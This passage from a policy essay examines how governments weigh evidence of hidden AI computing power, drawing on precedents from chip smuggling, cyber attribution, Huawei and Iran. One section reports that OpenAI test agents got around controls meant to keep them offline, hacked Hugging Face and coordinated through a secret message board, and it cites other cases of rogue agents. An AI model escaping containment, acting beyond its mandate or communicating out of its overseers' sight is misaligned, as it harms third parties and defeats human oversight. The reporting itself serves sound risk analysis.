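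Britain changed its mind much sooner. On 14 July 2020, it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected these measures and the January restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The British government attributed its decision to a new American sanction, not to new evidence of spying. In May, Washington had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, including chips from foreign factories. Huawei would have to find other suppliers, and the National Cyber Security Centre no longer thought it could vouch for equipment built with their chips. British experts therefore did have a new technical question to answer, but it was about the reliability of future components.

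The government also faced political pressure. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei, and China imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong two weeks before the announcement. Nobody can say what the government would have done without the chip sanctions, but the timing and the government's own explanation suggest that the sanctions mattered more than anything Washington had disclosed. A government that controls the supply of chips can sometimes get its allies to act without first convincing them.

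### Shanghai and Sony

Cyber attribution, establishing who carried out a hack, depends on evidence such as reused code and internet addresses. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant blamed a long campaign of commercial espionage on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant's report showed photographs of the unit's 12-storey building in Shanghai, and television crews went to film it.

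Photographs of the office block could not show whether anyone inside was hacking, so the case depended on records of break-ins at 141 organisations. Mandiant had watched the hackers connect to their own servers 1,905 times, and 97 per cent of those connections came from Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. It also released more than 3,000 technical details, including web domains and digital fingerprints of malicious software, which other companies could look for in their networks.

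China's defence ministry responded to Mandiant's report by saying that hackers can fake their IP addresses. Jeffrey Carr, an American security analyst, objected that Mandiant had not properly considered other culprits. But security experts and the American press generally accepted the report, and in 2014 the United States charged five officers from the unit.

The FBI had more trouble persuading people about the Sony hack. In December 2014, less than four weeks after the hack came to light, it announced that North Korea was responsible. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlaps in internet addresses, but withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources. Several security experts pointed out that hackers copy each other's code and hijack each other's servers. One company, Norse, blamed a former Sony employee instead. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, compared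 the FBI's request for trust to the Bush administration's before the invasion of Iraq.

In January 2015, James Comey, the FBI's director, said that the Sony hackers had sometimes failed to disguise their connections, revealing addresses used only by North Koreans. The *New York Times* then reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain both the government's confidence and its reluctance to say more. In 2016, a group of security companies led by Novetta published a technical analysis linking the Sony malware to a much larger family of attacks. Two years later, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer in a complaint of more than 170 pages that traced the email and social media accounts behind several hacks.

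By 2018, most specialists accepted that North Korea was responsible. The evidence was no easier to photograph than in 2014, but there was far more of it, and some came from companies that had done their own analysis. Opinion shifted when the evidence got stronger, as it had with the interior photographs of the Syrian reactor.

### What separated acceptance from doubt?

Independent access to the evidence mattered in all these cases, but did not always help the accuser. Other companies could search for Mandiant's technical details and find the same hackers. NORSAR could examine the signal from Kazakhstan, and found it too weak to support Yeaw's certainty. In Banbury, the examiners found bad engineering but no sign of Chinese interference. If audiences simply disliked abstract evidence, opening it to experts would not produce such different results, so weak proof explains these cases better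 than a dislike of abstract evidence does.

Sharing raw data also carries risks that a summary avoids. Once the CTBTO had published its coordinates, anyone could see that they fitted poorly with a single explosion at the test site. An accuser with a strong case should welcome such checking, but it may not know how strong its case will look to outsiders, especially if its best evidence has to stay secret.

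Much of the difference in how audiences responded came from what they would lose by agreeing, rather than from the quality of the evidence. Companies could accept Mandiant's report without giving up anything, and had good reason to look for the hackers. Germany faced retaliation and a large bill if it banned Huawei, and it did not do so even after receiving intelligence that its own foreign ministry reportedly described as proof. If an accuser takes an ally's refusal to act as disbelief, it may work on getting better evidence when the ally wanted compensation or protection.

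The effect of the Iraq war on trust is harder to isolate. Schneier cited the war when discussing the Sony hack, and Powell's presentation gives any later audience a reason to want more than an official's word. But PISM reports that experts who doubted the Chinese test recalled a 1997 mistake, when the CIA initially took an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. People seem to remember the failures that most resemble the claim they are judging. The first government to make an accusation about a secret training run would have no record of similar accusations, right or wrong, for people to judge it by.

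An ally without its own compute analysts would mainly struggle to know how many independent opinions it had heard, since even a joint statement by ten governments could depend on one estimate of one building's power supply. Suppose the ally from earlier went from 10 to 25 per cent because of Washington's assessment, which had a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second, equally reliable government reaches the same conclusion from its own data, the odds triple again and the ally should be at 50 per cent. But if the second government has only read Washington's briefing, its support adds almost nothing, and the ally should stay near 25 per cent.

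Outside experts would help, but many allies would probably consult the same few. Seismologists work in dozens of countries and have practised on thousands of earthquakes and nuclear tests. Far fewer people can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from its cooling units, and they have hardly any confirmed cases of covert AI projects to practise on. If several governments asked Epoch AI about the same site, they would all receive any mistake in its answer.

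## How has evidence of hidden AI hardware been received so far?

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had put restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. The companies had listed the chips in loan documents, so the reporters did not have to estimate anything from cooling fans. Six days later, CNBC reported that a Chinese satellite company had trained an AI model on 16 older Nvidia chips. In 2025, thermal images from Memphis showed that xAI was running about twice as many gas turbines as the mayor had said.

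These cases involve real evidence about AI hardware, but they are an imperfect guide to how people would react to a government's disclosure. The findings came from journalists, campaigners and private investigators, who mostly alleged that somebody had broken export or pollution rules. None of them asked allies to confront a rival over a dangerous training run.

### A serial number in Shanghai

The most powerful item in the Shanghai documents was a GB300 NVL72 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Filings to Chinese regulators in November gave the rack's serial number. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reporters entered the number in a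 public warranty database, which listed Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought the rack or when, and they traced it no further.

Anyone with the serial number could repeat that search, whereas the unnamed official who accused DeepSeek in February offered nothing outsiders could check. A borrower might invent collateral to get a loan, but an invented serial number would be very unlikely to match the right model.

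The evidence for some other chips at the site was weaker. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with older H200 chips, but gave no serial numbers for them. A customs record from May 2025 shows Kezhan receiving $11 million worth of "storage chassis" flown in from Malaysia, or about 42 of them at $264,108 each. Bloomberg thought this price was too high for storage equipment but about right for servers with chips of the H200's generation. The customs code was also the one for computing servers.

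Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence. No licence for the rack has come to light, and one seems unlikely, since President Trump had said he did not want these chips going to China. Nobody has explained how the rack got to Shanghai. The public evidence also does not establish what the rack was computing or for whom.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. Each is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. If the rack reached Shanghai without a licence, it alone disproves his claim.

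One such rack would be very poor evidence of a frontier training run, though. The slide's 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of them. Each Blackwell chip does roughly 2.5 times as much calculation as an H100, so the rack equals about 180 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about nine years to match the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

The site's operators have much bigger plans. Local media say the data centre, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, is meant to house up to 800,000 servers. Bloomberg compared the processing power in the construction plans with the planned energy supply, and concluded that Chinese chips would struggle to deliver that much computation with so little energy. Epoch AI reasons similarly about working sites, but Bloomberg's comparison only shows what the operators hoped to install, and nobody outside the project knows how far they have got.

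The companies also made little effort to hide the chips within China, describing them to Chinese lenders, one of which belonged to a local government agency. The filings are good evidence that restricted hardware reached China, and they suggest chip diversion, but they contain no sign of a covert AI project.

### The blacklist and the hearing

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 2.6 per cent on the day of the report. The fall is weak evidence of alarm about the chips themselves, because investors would worry about lost sales and penalties even if they thought the chips were harmless.

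The toughest government action that month came before the report. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, along with six other firms. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the seven firms now need a licence to receive American exports, which Commerce will refuse by default. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so the blacklist left out the Shanghai firms that had the chips.

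Bloomberg found significant overlap between Megaspeed and Shuoyao, and found that Megaspeed had shown investors a drawing of the Shanghai project in 2024 when describing its own largest data centre. But Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted Nvidia hardware there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Shuoyao describes their relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the blacklist, says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, and promises to fight the listing.

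The blacklisting probably owed more to publicity than to new technical evidence. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Huang later told senators that Nvidia's lawyer had made that decision after the company could not inspect some shipments. Commerce took another 17 months to act. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that by then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, and news had broken of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Investigators may also have found new evidence in November, but if so they did not publish it.

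The Senate hearing on 3 December probably did not result from the Shanghai find either, because International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* already listed the hearing when it covered Bloomberg's report. But Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the find at the hearing, saying that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in the Shanghai project (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Bloomberg had not traced any of the chips there to Megaspeed. Commentators made similar mistakes about the tremor at Lop Nur.

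At the hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, saying it had happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). But he said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and had never knowingly diverted its chips. In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. When Warren read those words back to him, he insisted they had been truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

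Nvidia's chief executive accepted the general charge of smuggling, and senators of both parties treated it as settled, although nobody had shown the public a photograph of a smuggled rack. This counts against the idea that audiences will not believe in hardware they cannot see. But American senators were easy to persuade, since most already distrusted China and could attack Nvidia with little risk to themselves. A foreign government that stood to lose something by agreeing would be a harder test, but there is little to report so far on how such governments have responded. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) links to a story in which Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government was reviewing how to strengthen its rules on illegal trade.

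Belief in the evidence had not yet led to a law either. At the time of the hearing, two bills to tighten chip export controls had bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed them. Warren said Huang had lobbied successfully against similar measures the year before.

### Sixteen chips and a satellite

CNBC published its story on the day of the hearing. Mint reports that Tesari, a private intelligence firm, had given CNBC Chinese company filings and news reports about Chang Guang, which runs China's largest commercial satellite network. In April 2026, the *Financial Times* had reported, citing leaked Iranian military documents, that Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought one of the network's satellites, TEE-01B, in September 2024. It said Iranian commanders had used the satellite to photograph American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan in March 2026, before and after drone and missile strikes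 on them. One strike damaged five refuelling aircraft. China's foreign ministry called the report untrue.

CNBC connected the satellite with Nvidia, but Chang Guang's own researchers had already published the evidence about the chips. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained on 15 million satellite images, using 16 Nvidia A800 chips over 150 days. The researchers tested the models on general tasks such as recognising objects and detecting changes between two pictures of the same place. The company was more explicit about military uses in a stock exchange filing, where it called its target-detection technology "a critical component in building a global database of key military targets".

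An A800 is about 30 per cent as fast as an H100, so the compute involved was tiny. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout. Nobody knows how long the Shanghai rack ran, so the table assumes 90 days.

| Hardware | Chips | H100-equivalents | Days | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang Guang's A800s | 16 | 5 | 150 | 3 × 10²² |
| Shanghai GB300 rack | 72 | 180 | 90 | 6 × 10²³ |
| The invented slide | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

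These 16 chips are only loosely connected to the strikes. The researchers submitted their paper in July 2025, about ten months after Iran reportedly bought the satellite, and they designed the models for the whole satellite network. Nobody has shown that Iran or Chang Guang used them to analyse TEE-01B's pictures of the bases. Sources also disagree about who built the satellite. Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* notes that the *Financial Times* named a different Chinese company, The Earth Eye. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, agrees with CNBC that Chang Guang built it, and adds that the satellite's declared purposes were civilian, such as farming and city mapping.

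The purchase of the chips may have been legal. Nvidia could sell A800s to Chinese commercial customers at times during 2022 and 2023, though not to military users. It is unclear when Chang Guang's chips were bought or who sold them. Nvidia says its deliveries to China complied with American rules.

Even so, the story reached the Senate within hours. Senator Jim Banks put CNBC's findings to Huang and asked, "How does that make you feel?" Huang answered, "Terrible, sir." He said he did not know how it had happened and promised to look into it.

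The number of chips can hardly explain that exchange. Chang Guang's 16 were worth about a thirty-sixth of the Shanghai rack, and Nvidia described the model as four generations old. The attacks on American bases are a much more likely reason. But this was one exchange in a hearing of more than three hours, the senators were already angry at the witness, and Banks had asked about feelings.

The sanctions are better evidence of what makes a government act. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that Washington sanctioned Chang Guang on 8 May, almost seven months before CNBC's story. Washington accused the company of collecting pictures of American and allied military sites to meet Iranian requests, and did not mention AI chips. The alleged help with attacks was enough without evidence about the company's compute.

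Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed over the risk that it would divert chips, which shows that a government can also act when there has been no attack. Even so, politicians do seem to cite a physical harm. Warren told the hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology "against us". The Shanghai loan filings don't mention the military, so they did not establish the danger she raised.

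### Turbines in Memphis

Neither the Shanghai story nor CNBC's depended on pictures of the chips. The Memphis case depended on pictures of the power supply. xAI was running its Colossus data centre partly on gas turbines, which emit pollutants that form smog.

The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines on the site in spring 2025 were in use. Thermal images showed 33 giving off heat, according to a count by *The Guardian* cited on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which commissioned the images and represented local opponents, also said that nearly all 35 were running.

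The county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, although the Federation of American Scientists' study says the company already had permits for 15 in 2024. According to the law centre's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), xAI had installed all 35 turbines without a permit. The thermal images therefore contradicted the mayor's statement but not a permit, since none had yet been granted.

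xAI's defenders argued that temporary equipment could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. After that, the number of turbines mattered less than the meaning of the rule, which a camera could no more settle than it could answer Hugh Gaitskell's question about the American missiles in Turkey.

xAI did remove the extra turbines, but it is hard to say how much the pictures contributed. Colossus began receiving 150 megawatts from a new substation on 1 May 2025, and the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) attributed the removal to this grid connection. International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* says xAI removed them only after the law centre gave formal notice in June that it intended to sue. The Chamber announced the removal before that notice, so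 the threat of a lawsuit cannot have prompted it, though it may have sped it up.

Opponents appealed against the July permit, but on 15 December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to uphold it, the Tri-State Defender reports. According to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025), the board cited "mootness", meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide. xAI said that the temporary turbines were gone and that it was running only the ones its permit allowed.

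The company then did something similar across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* describes early-2026 footage of more than a dozen turbines running without permits. Less than two weeks earlier, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had restated that such turbines needed permits. Mississippi's regulators replied that turbines parked on trailers were exempt. In April, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse complained that the federal agency had taken no action (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*).

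By July, xAI had installed 59 turbines for the project without federal permits, about double the 27 it had acknowledged in January, according to *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Reuters got the figure from emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, obtained through a public records request. The emails gave a fuller count than the drone, which showed only the turbines that were hot on a particular day.

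In Memphis and Southaven, the agencies did less about xAI's turbines than Washington did about Megaspeed, although there was no comparable public proof against Megaspeed. The thermal images of the turbines were clear, the pollution affected people living nearby, and the agencies already had the power to act. If pictures and physical harm were what made evidence persuasive, the turbines would have drawn the strongest official response of these cases. The responses probably differed because Washington wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, while the local authorities were more accommodating to xAI. Like Germany in the Huawei dispute, the local authorities had something to lose by accepting the accuser's conclusion.

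## Does the lack of a physical threat weaken the case for alarm?

In 1962, Sherman Kent could show NATO's ambassadors which cities the missiles in Cuba could reach. A missile has a range, a yield and a target, so people can work out roughly whom it would kill. Nobody could map the harm from a training run in that way, so an ally might accept every fact about a rival's hidden chips and still ask what harm they would do.

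A training run has no fixed effect, and the finished model will have many civilian uses. The model can do harm only as part of a later system, and only if someone misuses that system or loses control of it. Evidence of a training run is therefore at best indirect evidence of danger, which is an argument for staying calm. However, some of these points also apply to weapons.

### From compute to harm

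The accuser's case has a real gap, because evidence of covert compute doesn't show exactly what a model can do. Engineers know a warhead's rough yield before anyone fires it, but even a model's developers have to test it to learn its capabilities. Compute usually predicts test scores well, as Hendrycks and his co-authors point out, but the prediction can still be wrong for a particular model even when the correlation across many models is high.

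Evidence of compute can also miss improvements in training methods. GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4. If training efficiency triples every year, as in Rahman's figures, the same amount of compute was about 14 times as effective when GPT-5 came out 29 months later. Someone who knew only the size of the two runs would have seen a threefold increase when the effective increase was more than fortyfold. The accuser would have only a very rough estimate of a covert run's size.

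Civilian uses are a weaker reason for calm, because they make a dangerous project harder to recognise without making it less dangerous. A model good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy break into them. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear technology for decades, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

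A missile also needs a human decision before it hurts anyone, and that did not reassure people in 1962. AI may not need that decision. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney's critique of MAIM, points out that nuclear weapons can't launch themselves, whereas an advanced AI might escape its owner's control. This route to disaster is unfamiliar, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is. But it gives people another reason to worry about AI, since a rival's good intentions would not prevent it.

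### Would a lead bring decisive power?

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a big enough lead in AI would let one state dominate all the others. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this for several reasons. Progress may stay gradual enough that no country gets a large lead, and by their account China was only about six months behind the United States. A rival could also steal the leading model, which is a set of files. Nuclear-armed states could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep deterring a country with better AI.

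Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a gap of a few months might not stay small. They expect the leader to hand AI research over to AI systems in what they call an "intelligence recursion". They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the effects of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. A six-month head start would be worth five years of ordinary progress at ten times the normal pace, or sixty years at 120 times.

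Those figures depend entirely on the speed-up, and Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence for it is mostly what AI companies say they expect. The companies benefit when investors believe them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. That is a good reason to prepare for a recursion, but it doesn't make one more likely.

Part of their reply also helps their critics. They describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax" to show that a rival could sabotage a project. But a rival who can get in to sabotage a model can probably copy it too, and then the leader won't stay far ahead.

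The dispute is mainly about whether automated research would speed up progress a great deal before rivals could copy the results. The accuser's slide is not evidence either way, because a data centre full of automated researchers would look like any other. Timing is also in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, but they say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, the accuser might not have time to persuade anyone.

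The belief that AI could give one state a decisive lead can be dangerous even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race would come from states expecting the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would rather prepare the United States to withstand whatever AI its rivals build. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. An accuser who says a hidden training run could decide the balance of power therefore gives every listener with enough chips a reason to start one.

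### Iran's percentages

Numbers alone can keep governments alarmed for years, as they did over Iran's nuclear programme. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb normally needs about 90. Officials summed up the danger as "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb:

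breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work done per year

Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of work. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, each of which did a little under one unit a year. Iran would therefore have needed about a year to enrich enough for a bomb, which was the margin the negotiators wanted.

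Enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths. On 27 September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used a cartoon of a round bomb with a fuse to present this to the UN General Assembly. The cartoon had marks at 70 and 90 per cent, and he drew a red line near the top. The marks stood for progress towards a bomb, but a viewer could easily have taken them for levels of enrichment.

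Newspapers around the world printed the drawing, and many people laughed at it. It contained no evidence, so any effect it had came from making the figures memorable. It also left out that uranium is not a bomb until someone builds the rest of the weapon. A secret Israeli intelligence report from the following month, leaked in 2015, said Iran was "not performing the activity necessary to produce weapons".

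Breakout time is a more useful comparison for AI than a missile, because it too is abstract and concerns a technology with civilian uses. But it had a firmer basis than a chip count, because international inspectors had measured Iran's uranium and counted its centrifuges, and physics determined how much uranium a bomb needed. Physics sets no such threshold for AI compute. The slide's 100,000 H100s would produce about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day at 40 per cent utilisation. The "AI breakout time" would therefore be 29 days if an accuser decided that a model became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than nine months if the accuser chose 10²⁷.

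### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents carry out tasks on computers without a person approving each step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on some of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the agents worked together through a secret message board.

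The public evidence caused alarm even though it consisted mainly of a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks the attack among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI and says it jolted researchers and executives. OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models.

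People had little reason to doubt the story, because OpenAI had admitted that its own models were responsible. A government accused of running a secret project would deny it. The attack also had a named victim, and concrete harm seems to draw attention. Iranian strikes on American bases, for example, drew a senator's attention to a Chinese satellite company's 16 chips.

There have been other such incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security has counted 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend.

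These incidents show part of how compute could lead to harm. Existing models can break into other people's computers without being told to. Such break-ins are still far from a catastrophe, and they can't show how a hidden model would behave. But someone who thought loss of control was only science fiction should now take it more seriously.

The general public may have reacted less than the experts did. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in about a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 per cent in September, after the Hugging Face attack. But the question was about daily life, so people who had become more afraid of rogue agents might still have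 given the same answer.

### "You do it too"

A rival could also point out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were American. The accuser might be running larger projects than the hidden one and openly stating their purpose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Allies could then ask why only the other side's project is a threat, as they could with the American missiles in Turkey.

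The accuser could answer that its own projects are not secret, so outsiders can criticise them and other governments can prepare for them. But a project can be public in some respects and secret in others. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI was using only internally. And if other states threaten to sabotage AI projects, as MAIM's supporters expect them to, a cautious government has a defensive reason to hide even a peaceful one.

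Pointing to a broken promise would be a better answer, because it does not depend on whose project is larger. Iran had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so other countries could object to undeclared nuclear work without first deciding whether it was dangerous. No treaty limits training runs. An accuser might be able to show that a buyer passed on its chips after promising not to, but proving chip diversion would not establish that the model was a threat.

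The accuser could instead argue that the hidden project lacks safeguards. This argument is the most relevant to loss of control, which could hurt the accuser's allies whoever owned the model. But outsiders can't see a secret project's safeguards, so the accuser would need a witness or a document. The accuser's own record would also come up. OpenAI's models were working under reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. Only 24 per cent of the incidents that Manifold Security counted came with a full explanation of the cause, and half of the disclosures took 70 days or more. The accuser could fairly say that OpenAI had at least published a report and let outsiders investigate, but a rival could remove that modest advantage by inviting inspectors.

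### What frightens people?

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. The number of deaths a hazard caused poorly predicted how risky people thought it was. They worried most about hazards they dreaded, which tended to be catastrophic and hard to control. Hazards also differed in how new, invisible and poorly understood they were. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and these other traits, and a secret AI project plausibly would too.

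Elke Weber, another psychologist, argued in 2006 that people were not more afraid of climate change because distant dangers known mainly through statistics do not produce the gut reaction that makes people act. Her argument is compatible with Slovic's findings, because a danger can be frightening even when the evidence for it is not. Many people dread radiation but feel nothing when they see a reading in becquerels. A government presenting an estimate of a hidden data center's power use would have much the same problem.

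Recent polls found that many Americans fear AI in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent said that AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Gallup poll the previous year, nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025).

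In a July 2025 survey by the Australian National University, 77 per cent of respondents called "the use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people and businesses" a major or moderate threat over the next decade, compared with 64 per cent for military conflict, Startup Daily reports. The Lowy Institute (2026) found a smaller difference when it asked which threats to Australia's vital interests were "critical". Cyberattacks from other countries ranked first, at 62 per cent, while 57 per cent said a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan was critical.

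These answers count against the idea that people worry only about dangers they can picture. But the Australian question on AI assumed an attack, and a question about "businesses" might include ordinary online fraud. A question about a foreign data centre wouldn't assume an attack or fraud. People may also be worried about something else. In April 2026, Fox News found that American voters thought AI mainly hurt privacy and jobs.

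Even if voters are frightened, they might not support the accuser's policy. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. They might respond better to a warning about missing safeguards than to one about a Chinese lead. In June, 36 per cent told Pew that China was already more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent said the United States was, so many would not find a Chinese lead surprising.

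An accusation could also make Americans more willing to race. In Gallup's spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults, strong support for developing AI weapons rose by 13 points to 25 per cent in the scenario where other countries had developed them first (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)). However, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result.

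### Too calm, or calm for good reason?

Allies who do nothing after seeing the slide may be underrating the danger because nobody has made it vivid, or they may have thought about it and found the evidence of danger weak. The table shows how two allies could react very differently without either misreading the slide. Both put the chance that the covert AI project exists at 25 per cent. All the percentages are invented, and each assumes that any steps above it have come true.

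| Step | Doubtful ally | Worried ally |
|---|---|---|
| The covert AI project exists | 25% | 25% |
| Its model is ahead of everyone else's | 40% | 60% |
| The lead brings decisive power | 20% | 80% |
| The state uses that power against others | 50% | 80% |
| All four | 1% | about 10% |

Conclusive proof that the project existed would raise the first row to 100 per cent and quadruple both totals. The doubtful ally's total would then be 4 per cent, still well below the worried ally's starting total. A photograph of the server room could not close that gap, because the two allies disagree about what a lead in AI would bring. Both totals would be higher if they included loss of control, which could happen without anyone gaining a lead.

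An ally is too calm if they ignore the slide because megawatts are boring and have never considered these steps. That is true even if the chance of permanent domination by a rival turns out to be 1 per cent, since most people would not accept that risk if they could cheaply reduce it. A risk of that size would justify paying for better monitoring and asking for an inspection. Bombing the site would be hard to defend even at 10 per cent, because there would be a 90 per cent chance that the data centre would never have given anyone such power.

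## What would make evidence about computing power more convincing?

Better evidence could settle whether the hidden project exists, though not what a lead in AI could bring. The doubtful ally and the worried ally both put the chance that the project exists at only 25 per cent. How much a piece of evidence should change that estimate depends heavily on how often it would turn up if the accusation were false.

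If the evidence would appear 80 per cent of the time when there is a covert AI project, and with probability d when there isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ d. An ally might initially put the chance of such a project at 10 per cent.

| d | Likelihood ratio | Ally's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 82% |

Detecting more of the real projects helps much less. If a real project always produced the evidence but d stayed at 0.20, the ally's confidence would reach only 36 per cent.

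Honest error and deceit both add to d. The accuser may have mistaken a cloud company's ordinary site for something else, it may be exaggerating, or someone may have given it false information. Suppose a d of 0.20 consists of 0.15 for error and 0.05 for deceit. Flawless measurements would remove the part due to error, but would raise the ally's confidence in the accusation only to 64 per cent, because an ally who suspects a lie will suspect the measurements too. A photograph helps only if it lowers d. A picture of a long grey building makes it less likely that the accuser invented the building, but the innocent explanations for the building remain just as plausible.

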